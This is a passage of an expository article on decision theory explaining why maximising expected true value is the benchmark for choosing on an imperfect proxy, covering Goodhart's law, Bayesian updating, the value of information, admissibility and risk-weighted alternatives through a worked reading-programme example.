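# Maximising expected true value as the benchmark for acting on a proxy

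## Choosing an action when only a proxy for its value can be seen

Maximising expected true value is a rule in decision theory for choosing among actions when the chooser can see only an imperfect measure, or proxy, of how good each action is. The chooser uses the proxy scores and everything else they know to estimate how good each action would be on average, then takes the best one, which may not be the action with the highest proxy score. Decision theorists use the rule, applied with the right probabilities, as a benchmark for other methods, including those that take less work or are more cautious.

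Proxies are common because most of what people value is hard to measure. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosophy paper on when proxies do harm, Neth lists some familiar ones: test scores for education, step counts for health, GDP for welfare, and citation counts for good research. Each has some connection with what people care about but leaves part of it out.

### Actions, true values and errors

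A chooser takes exactly one action from a set A, once, with no trial beforehand and no second choice after seeing the result. A head teacher who must pick one reading programme for the coming year is in roughly this position.

Every action a has a *true value*, V(a), which is how good it really is by the standard that matters to the person the chooser acts for. In the school's case, V(a) might be the months of extra reading progress that the pupils make. The head cannot see this number. She can see a *proxy value*, U(a), such as the rise in test scores at schools that have already used the programme. The *error* is the difference between them:

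E(a) = U(a) − V(a), or equivalently U(a) = V(a) + E(a).

A positive error means the proxy makes the action look better than it is. The subtraction makes sense only if both quantities are on the same scale, so suppose the head has already converted test points into months of progress.

The equation defines the error without restricting its cause. Neth distinguishes several kinds of proxy, and their errors behave quite differently in this notation. In one case, the true value is x + y, where x is happiness and y is beauty, but the proxy measures only x. The error is then −y, and an action with a high score may sacrifice a great deal of beauty for a little happiness. In another case, the true value is a weighted sum, αx + βy, but the chooser does not know the weights and adds x and y unweighted. The error is then (1 − α)x + (1 − β)y, which changes with the features themselves. In a third case,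 the chooser cares about x but measures y because the two usually go together. The error is then y − x, which stays small only as long as x and y continue to go together.

Pure noise is the easiest case to analyse. The proxy's error is random and averages zero whatever the true value is, and statisticians call such a proxy *unbiased*. Test scores are close to unbiased when the errors come from some classes having a good day and others a bad one, but not when the test rewards drilling, because then every programme that consists of drill scores too high.

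### Prior, likelihood, posterior

The head needs probabilities to infer a programme's true value from its score. Suppose she knows that one reading programme in five works and adds 10 months of progress, while the other four add nothing. This is her *prior*, the probability distribution over true values that she holds before seeing any score. A trial shows only whether there is a large rise in test scores. There is a large rise for 80 per cent of programmes that work, and for 20 per cent of programmes that do nothing, where it comes from luck or lessons in exam technique. These percentages give the *likelihood*, which is the probability of the observation given each possible true value.

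Now a programme shows a large rise. Out of 100 programmes, 20 work, and 16 of those show the rise. The other 80 do nothing, and 16 of those show it too. So 32 programmes show a large rise, and half of them work. The head's *posterior*, her distribution after taking the observation into account, therefore gives the programme a probability of one half of working. In general, Bayes' theorem gives the posterior by multiplying the prior probability of each possible true value by the likelihood of the observation, then rescaling the results so that they add up to one.

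The *expected value* of an action is the average of its possible values, each weighted by its probability. Before the trial, the programme's expected value was 0.2 × 10 = 2 months. After the trial, it was 0.5 × 10 = 5 months. Each programme in the example is worth either 10 months or nothing, and 5 months is the average over all programmes with this trial result.

The notation *argmax* f(a) over the set A means the action a in A at which f(a) is largest. If three programmes have expected values of 5, 4 and 3 months, the maximum is 5 months and the argmax is the programme with that value.

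True values usually vary more finely than "10 months or nothing". If the error is independent of the true value, Bayes' theorem for a single action with score u becomes

p(v | u) = p(v) · pₑ(u − v) / ∫ p(v′) · pₑ(u − v′) dv′.

Here p(v) is the prior density at the true value v, and pₑ is the density of the error. An action worth v receives the score u exactly when its error is u − v, so the likelihood is the error density at u − v. The integral in the denominator normalises the posterior. Since pₑ can differ between actions, two programmes with the same score can have very different posteriors, as when one score comes from a rise across four hundred schools and the other from an equal rise in one school.

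A *belief distribution* combines these ingredients into a joint probability distribution over true values and observations. The posterior for any set of observations follows from it.

### Goodhart's law

The usual warning against simply taking the action with the highest score is Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that any pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, start from the popular version, that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, remark that writers have since widened the term, perhaps so far that it is now ambiguous.

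Their own paper is an attempt to tidy this up. It builds on a forum post, Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017), which separated at least four mechanisms by which a proxy fails under optimisation:

- Regressional: choosing for a high proxy also chooses for a high error, so a random seven-footer is probably a worse basketball player than his height suggests.
- Extremal: a relationship that holds over the ordinary range breaks down at extreme values, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds beyond its design limits.
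- Causal: the chooser's own intervention breaks the link between proxy and goal, as when a teacher alters the grades and nobody learns anything more.
- Adversarial: other people with aims of their own exploit the proxy, as in the (possibly legendary) story of Indians who bred cobras to collect a colonial bounty on dead ones.

Manheim and Garrabrant call the regressional form of Goodhart's law the simplest and most fundamental, because any inexact measure gives rise to it. It requires only some noise and a choice based on the noisy figure, with no hostile party or change in how the world works. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* denies that it is an instance of Goodhart's law at all. Its arithmetic is the simplest of the forms, and much of the argument over Bayesian methods has been about it.

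### Three programmes

A small example with only regressional error is enough to compare rules for choosing. The head has three options: a familiar programme F, a new programme N, and the default D, which is to carry on as before. She measures value on a scale where the true values of programmes follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root, the standard deviation, is also 1 here. About two programmes in three therefore have a true value between −1 and 1, and about 95 in 100 between −2 and 2.

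| Action | Proxy value U(a) | Variance of the error |
|---|---|---|
| F, the familiar programme | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| N, the new programme | 6 | 9 |
| D, the default | 0.5 | 0 |

The errors of F and N are also normal with mean 0, and are independent of the true values and of each other. Their standard deviations are about 0.5 for F and about 3 for N. For example, F might have years of results from many schools, while N has had one small trial with spectacular scores. D has no error because the school already knows what its present teaching achieves, so D's true value is known to be 0.5. The head knows every number in the table and the distribution of true values, and has no other evidence.

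Maximising the proxy means choosing argmax U(a), which is N.

### The benchmark rule and its history

The benchmark rule is to take the action with the highest expected true value under the ideal posterior:

a* = argmax E_φ[ V(a) | Obs ], over all a in A.

Obs is everything the chooser has observed, which in the example is the three proxy values. The subscript φ marks the *ideal belief distribution*, which exact Bayesian updating yields from a well-specified prior containing all available knowledge. The action a* is the *benchmark action*, also called the Bayes-optimal action.

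Expected-value maximisation is much older than its use to correct for bad proxies, which owes a good deal to decision analysis, the applied field in which analysts estimate the worth of investments and other options for decision-makers. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that an executive who always takes the option with the highest estimate will be disappointed on average, even if every estimate is unbiased. Their remedy, which they called "disciplined skepticism", was to put a prior on the true values, model the accuracy of the estimates with a conditional distribution, and rank the options by posterior mean instead of raw estimate.

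"Evaluation of multilevel decision trees" was published a year after Smith and Winkler's paper and has a similar Bayesian analysis, according to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post by a co-author of the later paper on a Columbia University statistics blog. By the post's count, the later paper has been cited three times in twenty years.

Muehlhauser (2011) brought the remedy to a different readership in *The optimizer's curse and how to beat it*, a post on LessWrong, an internet forum devoted to rationality and artificial intelligence. In the post, a business executive has three months and $50,000 to evaluate her options. Muehlhauser defines the "true" expected value of an option as the figure she would reach with unlimited time, money and computing power. This differs a little from V(a) as defined above, since a perfect analysis can still leave the outcome to chance. One commenter objected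 that the adjusted figures were just new estimates, open to the same problem as the old ones. Another could not see which prior to use.

Both worries came up again in 2019, when posts on the forum addressed Goodhart's law directly. Armstrong (2019), in *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem*, argued that a designer can avoid Goodhart problems by properly representing uncertainty about the goal instead of fixing on one objective function. Demski (2019), in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, replied that this was too optimistic and withdrew his earlier claim that Bayesian reasoning defeats the regressional form of Goodhart's law. He agreed that maximising the expectation is the best strategy if the true objective is a draw from the chooser's distribution, but argued that nobody is entitled to assume this, because the world is far more complicated than any distribution a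 chooser can write down.

In 2023 a team at AI Safety Camp, a programme for small-group research projects, distinguished the ideal distribution, φ, from the *estimated belief distribution*, φ̃, which is all an actual chooser has. The team held that maximising expected true value is optimal under φ. Someone who maximises expected value under φ̃ is again maximising a proxy for what they want. The team was unsure what exactly makes a distribution ideal, and whether each situation has only one ideal distribution.

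## Why no rule with the same information does better on average

The camp team's claim that maximising expected true value is optimal under φ has a short proof, which holds for errors of any shape, biased or unbiased. A small table of cases is enough to show the whole idea.

### The proof in a small case

Suppose the head can either adopt the reading programme, which has one chance in five of adding 10 months of progress, or keep her present scheme, which is sure to add 3 months. She will see the trial result before choosing. A rule assigns an action to each result she might see. Holmstrom (2016), in *Lecture Slides*, calls such a rule a strategy and defines it as a function from signals to actions. With two possible results and two actions, there are four rules.

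As before, 32 such programmes in 100 show a large rise, and 16 of those work. Of the other 68, 4 work.

| Trial result | Programmes | Total months if she adopts | Total months if she keeps the present scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large rise | 32 | 160 | 96 |
| No large rise | 68 | 40 | 204 |

Each rule's result is the sum of one total from each row. Always adopting gives 160 + 40 = 200 months, and always keeping the present scheme gives 300. Adopting only after a large rise gives 160 + 204 = 364, while adopting only when there is no large rise gives 136. The benchmark rule uses the larger total in each row, so no other rule can have a higher sum.

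The general proof does the same for any number of rows. Let u stand for everything the chooser sees, which is the full list of proxy values, one for each action. Write f(u, a) for the expected true value of action a given that list:

f(u, a) = E_φ[ V(a) | U = u ].

Now let d be any rule that sees only u. Wherever the scores are u, the rule takes the same action, d(u), and the average true value over those cases is f(u, d(u)). Averaging over all the lists of scores that might turn up gives the rule's overall expected true value:

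E_φ[ V(d(U)) ] = E_φ[ f(U, d(U)) ].

For any particular u, the number f(u, d(u)) is at most the largest value of f(u, a) over all actions a, since d(u) is one of those actions. An average cannot rise when every number in it stays the same or falls, so

E_φ[ f(U, d(U)) ] ≤ E_φ[ maxₐ f(U, a) ].

The right-hand side is what the benchmark rule achieves. The argument holds however d works. For example, d could take the highest score, ignore every programme with fewer than ten schools behind it, or pick at random.

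*Accuracy-based argument for Conditionalization* (2013) sets out the same reasoning for a finite number of possible worlds and credits it to Brown. Philosophers have mostly used it to justify Bayesian updating itself, a use that Pettigrew (2019), in *What is conditionalization, and why should we do it?*, traces to Savage, Good and Brown. Someone who updated their probabilities in a non-Bayesian way and then maximised expected value would still be following some rule d, so the inequality covers that rule too. No other way of updating therefore leads to better decisions on average, as judged by the prior.

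The head could also write a complete plan before the trial instead of choosing after seeing the result. Holmstrom notes that the two procedures agree when there is only one agent and every signal has a positive probability. They agree in the table because the best plan consists of the best choice in each row.

### Shortfall

The gap between the two sides of the inequality is the *shortfall* of the rule d:

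S(d) = E_φ[ maxₐ f(U, a) − f(U, d(U)) ].

Given the scores, the quantity inside the brackets is how far the posterior mean of the action d picks falls below the highest one. Its expectation is zero if, with probability one, d picks an action with the highest posterior mean, and positive otherwise.

The calculation for programmes F, N and D uses the posterior mean of a normally distributed true value observed with normally distributed error. Holmstrom gives the formula in terms of *precision*, which is one divided by the variance. The posterior mean is an average of the prior mean and the observed score, each weighted by its precision. Here the prior mean is 0 and the prior precision is 1, so the formula reduces to the score divided by one plus the variance of the error. The calculation also assumes that the programmes' true values are independent, so one programme's score gives no information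 about another's true value.

| Action | Proxy value | Weight on the score | Posterior mean | Posterior variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F, the familiar programme | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.5 / 1.25 = 1.2 | 0.2 |
| N, the new programme | 6 | 0.1 | 6 / 10 = 0.6 | 0.9 |
| D, the default | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The proxy maximiser takes N, which has an expected true value of 0.6. The benchmark action is F, at 1.2. Following the proxy therefore falls short by 0.6, half of what the head could have expected. N still has a slightly higher expected true value than carrying on as before, even after the formula cuts its score by nine tenths.

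Both choosers see the same three scores, but the benchmark gains by making better use of them. The gain can be large even when all the errors come from one distribution. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give a case where true values have a variance of 1 and every proxy value is off by exactly 10, upwards or downwards with equal chance. Suppose the true values centre on 0 and two actions score 11 and −8. The score of 11 means a true value of 1 or 21, and 21 is almost impossible. The score of −8 means a true value of 2 or −18, and −18 is almost impossible, so the action that scores −8 is the better choice.

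### Coin flips and fixed choices

Randomising cannot help, because any lottery over actions gives a weighted average of their posterior means, and an average cannot exceed the largest number in it. For example, a rule that tosses a coin between F and N has an expected true value of 0.9, halfway between 1.2 and 0.6. If two actions tie for the highest posterior mean, tossing a coin between them gives the same expected true value as choosing either one.

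The benchmark rule also cannot do worse in expectation than the best fixed action. A fixed action such as "always keep the present scheme" is a rule that gives the same answer whatever the trial shows, so the inequality already covers it. Ahmed and Salow generalise this observation in *Don't Look Now*, arguing that a rational agent will make her action depend on the answer to any question whenever she can do so freely, because ignoring the answer counts as one way of depending on it.

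### The value of free information

If the chooser can always ignore an observation, and making it does not itself reduce the value of any option, the observation cannot lower the expected value of the best choice. In the table, the head's best choice without a trial is to keep the present scheme, which adds 3 months. With the trial she expects 3.64 months, so the trial is worth 0.64 months to her. If the present scheme added 6 months instead of 3, the trial would be worth nothing, because she would keep the scheme whatever the trial showed.

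I. J. Good published a proof of this in 1967. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) recounts the puzzle behind it. A. J. Ayer had asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less, if each correctly measures how far its own evidence supports the conclusion. Good answered that the probability based on more evidence leads to better decisions in expectation. He added that consulting one's existing records is also an observation, so the argument favours using all the evidence one already has as well as collecting more. This is one reason for requiring φ to include everything the chooser knows.

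Good had several forerunners. Torsell finds a version of the argument in a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, and another in Savage's 1954 book. Ramsey's *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990), a short note from the 1920s published posthumously, also contains a proof.

The argument compares a sum of maxima with a maximum of sums. Ahmed and Salow explain it with taxes. A government that wants the largest total income could impose one tax regime on the whole country, or give each state the regime that produces the most income there. The second policy produces at least as much income in total because it produces at least as much in every state. The states correspond to the possible observations and the regimes to the actions. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, adds that the gain is strictly positive if there is any probability that the information will change the decision.

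Free information can do harm in a particular case, even though it does no harm in expectation. Of the 32 programmes that show a large rise, 16 do nothing, and a head who adopts one of those loses the 3 months she would have had without the trial. If she adopts one of the other 16, she gains 7 months more than she would have had without it. Over 100 programmes, the gains total 112 months and the losses 48, so the trial is worth 64 months.

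The statistician David Blackwell asked when one source of information is better than another for every purpose. *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) uses the definition that one experiment is more informative than another if any risk attainable with the second is also attainable with the first. *Two Remarks on Blackwell's Theorem* expresses the idea in terms of decisions, where the better source guarantees a higher expected utility whatever the decision problem. Holmstrom gives an equivalent test, which is that the worse source must be a *garbling* of the better one, meaning that one could produce it by randomly scrambling the better source's results.

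Suppose a careless clerk reverses one trial result in ten before it reaches the head. She now hears of a large rise for 35.6 programmes in 100 on average, of which 14.8 work. Adopting only the programmes with a reported large rise gives her 3.41 months on average, less than the 3.64 from the true results but more than the 3 she would get without a trial. Many pairs of sources can't be ranked this way because neither is a garbling of the other, and each is better for some decisions.

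Good's theorem has limits too. Skyrms points out that making the observation must not change what is being observed, and gives the example of an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello tests a match by lighting it. The chooser must also be sure that she will update correctly and then choose the best action. *Can free evidence be bad?* finds that the theorem does not extend to people with imprecise beliefs under the plausible existing decision theories for imprecision.

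Ahmed and Salow describe a stranger failure, in which a viewer does worse by looking at an unmarked clock. Its hand points in one of 60 directions, and she can tell the position only to within one place either way. She can buy a bet that the hand is on an odd number or a bet that it is on an even one. Each costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if it wins. Before looking, she gives each bet a 50% chance of winning, so she declines both. If the hand is at 53, she can tell from a glance that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those are even, so she buys the even bet and loses. The same thing happens at every position.

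Her possible pieces of evidence overlap, and she cannot tell exactly which one she has received. If she knew that her evidence was "52, 53 or 54", she could work out that the hand was at 53, since no other position produces that evidence. The proof sorts cases by what the chooser sees, so the possible observations must exclude one another. Pettigrew lists this requirement among the assumptions of the standard arguments for Bayesian updating. Some philosophers deny that all learning meets it, but he thinks everyone would accept it for cases such as reading digital bathroom scales. Reading a proxy value printed in a report is a similar case, so the clock example does not undermine the benchmark for a head with three scores in front of her.

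### The benchmark action can turn out badly

The head who takes F has made the best choice available on her evidence, but she may still regret it. The posterior variances in the table imply about a 6 per cent chance that F is really worse than the default and about a 28 per cent chance that N is really better than F. In the second case, a head who simply followed the proxy would end up with the better programme. Neither result would show that the benchmark rule was mistaken, because the rule is only meant to do best on average.

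The theorem compares only rules that use the same information, so a chooser with more information can do better. Someone who could see the true values of F and N and took the better of the two would average about 1.4, against 1.2 for the benchmark.

### What the proof assumes

The inequality itself is hard to dispute. Its use as a standard for real choices rests on five premises.

- φ is correct. Every average in the proof is an average under φ, and if φ misstates how often high scores mislead, the inequality says little about the results the head would really get.
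- The expected value is the right summary of a risky action. Someone who cares about the spread of outcomes as well as their average may rank the rules differently.
- The expectations exist and some action attains the maximum. An action that pays 2ⁿ with probability 1/2ⁿ, for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, has an infinite expected value, and subtracting one infinity from another gives no shortfall. If there is an endless list of actions worth 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, none is best, though the chooser can get as close to 1 as she likes. Neither problem arises with finitely many actions of finite expected value.
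- Computation is free. The proof counts the value of the chosen action but not the time or money spent finding it.
- The environment does not respond to the choice rule. The proof compares d with the benchmark using the same f(u, a) for both, so the value of an action must not depend on the rule that led to it.

### An opponent who predicts the rule

The last premise fails when an opponent can work out how the chooser thinks. Suppose the head wants a test to uncover what her pupils have not learnt. She can set it on fractions or geometry, and the pupils will revise only the topic they expect. The test is worth 1 if it covers the topic they skipped and 0 otherwise. The pupils know the head well enough to predict her choice under any rule except tossing a coin.

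Every rule that doesn't randomise now earns 0, because the pupils will have revised whichever topic it selects. Tossing a fair coin earns 1/2, so randomising helps, which contradicts the earlier result.

The proof fails because f is no longer a fixed function. If the pupils expect fractions, geometry is worth 1 and the head should switch to it, but pupils who can predict the switch will revise geometry. Demski and Garrabrant make the general point that taking an argmax assumes one can treat outcomes as a function of actions. That is hard when the environment contains copies of the agent or reliable predictions of its actions.

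Demski argues in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* that the adversarial form of Goodhart's law belongs to game theory, where *mixed strategies*, which choose at random with set probabilities, are often useful. He writes that overcoming it "seems to require randomization", and cites quantilizers, which sample from the better-scoring actions instead of taking the top one. He concedes that such game-theoretic thinking falls more or less within Bayesianism, but objects that the simple story about Bayesian uncertainty leaves it out.

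Given that concession, the reply is to include what the pupils revised in φ. If they have already revised, and their choice did not depend on the head's rule, she needs only a probability p that they revised fractions. A test on fractions is then worth 1 − p and a test on geometry is worth p. The better of the two is worth at least 1/2, so choosing by coin toss cannot do better on average.

If the pupils do respond to her rule, she should compare policies instead of tests. Let q be the probability that her policy selects fractions. The pupils revise whichever topic is more likely, so the probability that the test is on the other topic is the smaller of q and 1 − q, and this is the policy's expected true value. It is greatest at q = 1/2, where it equals 1/2. The fair coin therefore maximises expected true value when φ includes the pupils' response and the set of actions includes lotteries.

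The reply succeeds, but "randomising cannot help" now holds only when nothing in the environment reacts to the rule. The head also has to stick to her policy. Suppose pupils who face a fair coin revise fractions because they prefer that topic. Geometry is then the better test, so a head who reconsiders after they have revised will drop the coin and choose geometry. Pupils who foresee this will revise geometry, and she is back to 0. Planning in advance and choosing afterwards now lead to different decisions, which is why Holmstrom's statement that they agree is limited to problems with one agent.

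A predictor can also give a chooser reason to refuse free information. Skyrms uses Newcomb's problem, in which a chooser may take an opaque box alone or take it together with a transparent box holding $1,000. An experimenter has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if her test predicted that he would take that box alone. *Evidential decision theory* rates an action by the expected utility conditional on performing it. It recommends taking the opaque box alone, since doing so is evidence that the million is there. Now the experimenter offers a free look inside first, and warns that her predictions are just as accurate for people who have that option. The evidential chooser expects that he would take both boxes after looking, whatever he saw, and that this would be evidence that the opaque box was empty, so he refuses to look. Good's proof does not cover this chooser, because it uses Savage's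 theory, which weights the possible states by probabilities that do not depend on the act.

In a comment under his post, Demski adds that the adversary need not be real. People may talk of an opponent because they want stronger guarantees, even if that means giving up some decision-theoretic optimality. The reply about modelling the opponent does not apply to this case, because nobody is reacting to the rule. Suppose the head thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the pupils revised fractions, and their revision had nothing to do with her rule. A test on fractions is worth 0.7 in expectation, but it earns nothing if they did revise fractions. Tossing a coin gives her an even chance of catching them out whichever topic they revised, so it is worth 0.5, which is 0.2 less.

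## Why average value, and not some other summary of the risks

A head might reasonably give up some expected value for a guarantee. She might apply the same caution to programmes F, N and D, and rank them by how well each would do if things went rather badly. One such rule ranks programmes by the 5th percentile of the posterior, the value that a programme has only a 5 per cent chance of falling below. In a normal distribution this lies 1.645 standard deviations below the mean.

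| Action | Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation | 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| F, the familiar programme | 1.2 | 0.447 | 0.46 |
| N, the new programme | 0.6 | 0.949 | −0.96 |
| D, the default | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The cautious rule selects D, narrowly ahead of F. Its shortfall is 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7, which is worse than the 0.6 lost by a head who takes the scores at face value and picks N. This is odd, since the cautious head has at least used her evidence correctly. She and the benchmark chooser start from the same posterior and differ only in how they turn a spread of possible values into one number. The optimality proof depends on the assumption that this number should be the average.

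### The long run

One traditional defence of using average value appeals to repeated gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Expected Utility* presents a version of the argument from the probabilist William Feller. By the laws of large numbers, if someone takes the same gamble many times and the results are independent, her average gain per gamble is overwhelmingly likely to be close to the expected value.

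Suppose an education authority will choose a hundred programmes over the years, all independent and each with the same posterior as F. Their average true value has a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of only 0.045, so its 5th percentile is about 1.13. Even an official who cared only about that percentile would prefer these programmes to a hundred defaults at 0.5, so the cautious rule no longer disagrees with the benchmark.

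The uncertainty about F's true value remains even if the authority puts F itself into a hundred schools. That value is the same everywhere, so the 5th percentile of the average stays at 0.46. The encyclopedia entry gives a medical example of the same failure, in which one ineffective course of antibiotics makes it more likely that the next will fail too. The long-run argument also requires the gains to add up, and they often do not, because the tenth million dollars matters less than the first. People also make many of their most important choices only once or twice. The argument therefore supports averaging for someone who faces many separate risks whose values add up. A head choosing one programme is not in that position, unless she regards the choice as one of many in her career.

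### Coherent preferences

In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published an argument that applies to single choices. It concerns preferences between lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with their probabilities, and it has four axioms:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if she ranks a first lottery at least as high as a second, and the second at least as high as a third, she ranks the first at least as high as the third.
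- Continuity: if a lottery falls between two others in her ranking, she is indifferent between it and some mixture of those two.
- Independence: if she prefers one lottery to another, she still prefers it when a coin toss might replace either of them with the same third lottery. The same goes for any other chance of replacement short of certainty.

Anyone whose preferences satisfy the axioms ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function. To construct the head's utility function, we give 0 months of extra progress a utility of 0 and 10 months a utility of 1. We then ask her what chance of 10 months, and otherwise 0 months, would be exactly as good as a certain 3 months. Continuity guarantees that such a chance exists. If she says 60 per cent, 3 months has a utility of 0.6. Independence then lets her replace every outcome in a lottery with the equivalent chance of 10 months,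 and the total chance of 10 months is the lottery's expected utility.

This changes what she should do with a programme that has shown a large rise, and so has an even chance of adding 10 months. In months, adopting it is worth 5 on average and keeping the present scheme is worth 3. On her utility scale, adopting it is worth 0.5 and keeping the present scheme is worth 0.6. The theorem supports the second calculation, so she should keep the present scheme. V must be on the utility scale before anyone averages it. Months are the right unit only for a head who would accept a 30 per cent chance of 10 months in place of a certain 3.

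She also has to convert the proxy, and a proxy that is unbiased in months will generally be biased on a curved scale. The zero and the unit of the scale are still arbitrary. Shortfalls of 0.6 and 0.7 could equally be written as 6 and 7, but their ratio would stay the same.

Savage's 1954 theorem derives probabilities from preferences instead of taking them as given. The preferences are between acts, each of which assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world, and they include preferences between bets. If the head would rather bet on rain than on snow for the same prize, she considers rain more likely. Savage's main axiom, the *sure-thing principle*, is a counterpart of Independence. If two acts have the same result unless some event happens, a preference between them should depend only on their results if it does happen. The theorem produces a single probability function along with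 the utility function.

Savage had to assume a very rich supply of acts, including, for each outcome, an act that produces it in every possible state. The encyclopedia entry reports Luce and Suppes's objection that no act could bring total bliss for everyone in a state where a meteor has wiped out the human race. A further limitation for a benchmark is that the probabilities are whatever the head's preferences reveal, and the axioms don't require them to equal φ.

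To get from these theorems to advice, we need two premises that nobody can prove mathematically. The first is that rationality requires us to follow the axioms. The second is that someone whose preferences fit a utility function really has those utilities and beliefs. Several philosophers reject the second premise, because the same preferences also fit descriptions in which the person has incoherent beliefs and does not maximise expected utility. Even if both premises are true, the utility function need not be V. If V measures goodness independently of anyone's preferences, a head could satisfy every axiom while maximising the expected square root of V.

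Neth's broader complaint is that obeying the axioms gives "extremely thin normative guidance". Someone who always takes the highest test score is maximising a utility function, U, and so violates no axiom. Neth's example is an AI system that obeys all the axioms and could still kill everyone. Telling such a system to learn people's preferences doesn't help, because under suitable assumptions that is the same task as learning their utility function. The theorems therefore support averaging but don't determine what to average.

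### Rules that nothing dominates

Abraham Wald, who founded statistical decision theory, rated each rule separately in every possible state of the world, without starting from a prior. The head's original choice, between the reading programme and a scheme that is sure to add 3 months, involves two states and four rules.

| Rule | Average months if the programme works | Average months if it does nothing | Best when the prior chance of its working is |
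|---|---|---|---|
| Always adopt | 10 | 0 | above 63% |
| Adopt only after a large rise | 8.6 | 2.4 | between 10% and 63% |
| Always keep the present scheme | 3 | 3 | below 10% |
| Adopt only if there is no large rise | 4.4 | 0.6 | never |

One rule *dominates* another if it does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. A rule is *admissible* if no other rule dominates it. The rule of adopting only after a large rise dominates the perverse rule in the last row. The other three rules are admissible, and each has the highest expected value under some prior, which makes it the Bayes rule for that prior.

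Wald's *complete class theorem* generalises this. Rougier (2017), in *Statistical Decision Theory*, gives a proof with a picture, using losses instead of gains. Each rule is a point whose coordinates are its results in the two states. Choosing between rules at random fills in the shape between the points. The admissible rules lie along the edge of the shape that faces the better results. A prior fixes the slope of a straight line. If the line slides in from the side of the better results, it first touches the shape at the Bayes rule for that prior. Changing the slope moves the point of contact along the whole edge.

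*On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (Duanmu and Roy, 2016) sets out the conditions the theorem needs. With finitely many states and finite losses, every admissible rule is a Bayes rule, and every Bayes rule whose prior gives some weight to each state is admissible. With infinitely many states, this can fail unless strong conditions of compactness and continuity hold. For example, if the head estimates the true value of a single programme by its raw score, the errors are normal, and the penalty is the square of the mistake, her method is admissible but isn't the Bayes rule for any prior. It is only the limit of Bayes rules as the variance of the prior grows without bound. Charles Stein showed that such limits can be bad rules. If she estimates three or more programmes this way and adds up the penalties, another method dominates hers.

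A Bayes rule may be inadmissible, according to *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* (2021). This can happen when the prior gives no weight to some state, because a needless loss in that state does not lower the average value.

The complete class theorem is good evidence that a sensible rule will look as if someone with a prior chose it. It is weaker as a defence of averaging, because the risks it compares are already averages over the trial's random results. Duanmu and Roy define the risk of a rule in each state as its expected loss, and *Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* objects that the theorem assumes a utility function at the outset. The post *there are no coherence theorems* goes further, denying that any of the theorems of Wald, von Neumann and Morgenstern, or Savage shows that people who do not maximise expected utility are liable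 to pursue dominated strategies.

Admissibility also doesn't pick out a prior. A head who always keeps the present scheme has an admissible rule, but nobody could tell from her choices alone whether she is averse to risk or just thinks that reading programmes hardly ever work. Rougier warns that having an inadmissible rule is not yet a reason to switch to just any admissible one. For example, always adopting is admissible, but it does worse than the inadmissible perverse rule if the programme does nothing.

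### Caring more about the worse outcomes

The French economist Maurice Allais published the best-known objection to Independence in 1953. Someone draws a ticket numbered from 1 to 100 and faces two separate choices.

| Option | Tickets 1–10 | Ticket 11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safer | $100m | $100m | $100m |
| First choice, riskier | $500m | $0 | $100m |
| Second choice, safer | $100m | $100m | $0 |
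| Second choice, riskier | $500m | $0 | $0 |

Many people take the safer option in the first choice and the riskier one in the second. No utility function gives both of these options the higher expected utility. Within each choice, the options differ only on tickets 1 to 11, and the two choices are identical on those tickets, so whichever option has the higher expected utility in one choice must also have it in the other.

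The philosopher Lara Buchak defends these preferences with a rule that she calls risk-weighted expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), a companion entry on rivals to expected utility, sets it out. Arrange the possible utilities from worst to best, u₁ to uₙ. Start from the worst, then add each step up, weighted by a function r of the probability of getting at least that far:

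REU = u₁ + Σ r(probability of at least uᵢ) · (uᵢ − uᵢ₋₁), for i from 2 to n.

If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², unlikely improvements count for less than their probability. Suppose $500 million is worth 2, $100 million is worth 1 and nothing is worth 0. With r(p) = p², the safer option scores higher in the first choice (1 against 0.9901), and the riskier option scores higher in the second (0.02 against 0.0121). Under the same weighting, the head's even chance of 10 months is worth only 2.5 months, so she keeps the present scheme even if every month matters equally to her.

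Savage thought that people with Allais's preferences were making a mistake. Others have tried to reconcile these preferences with expected utility by redescribing the outcomes. Getting nothing after turning down a certain $100 million is worse than merely getting nothing, because it also brings regret. But redescription can make any preferences fit the theory, so John Broome suggested treating outcomes as different only where the difference justifies a preference between them.

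A stronger case against Buchak's rule comes from choices over time. Suppose the person in the first choice can learn, before choosing, whether her ticket is among the first eleven. If it is, she must choose between a certain $100 million and ten chances in eleven of $500 million. She now values the gamble at (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, so she will take it. Looking first therefore gives her the riskier option overall, which she values at 0.9901. She values choosing the safer option without looking at 1, so she would refuse the information even though it is free.

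Defenders of the rule can reply that she should make a plan and keep to it, or that avoiding such information is reasonable for someone who cares about risk. Either reply means abandoning the optimality proof's method of choosing the best action for each observation separately. If she takes the action that looks best after each observation, she follows a plan that she ranks second.

### Unknown odds

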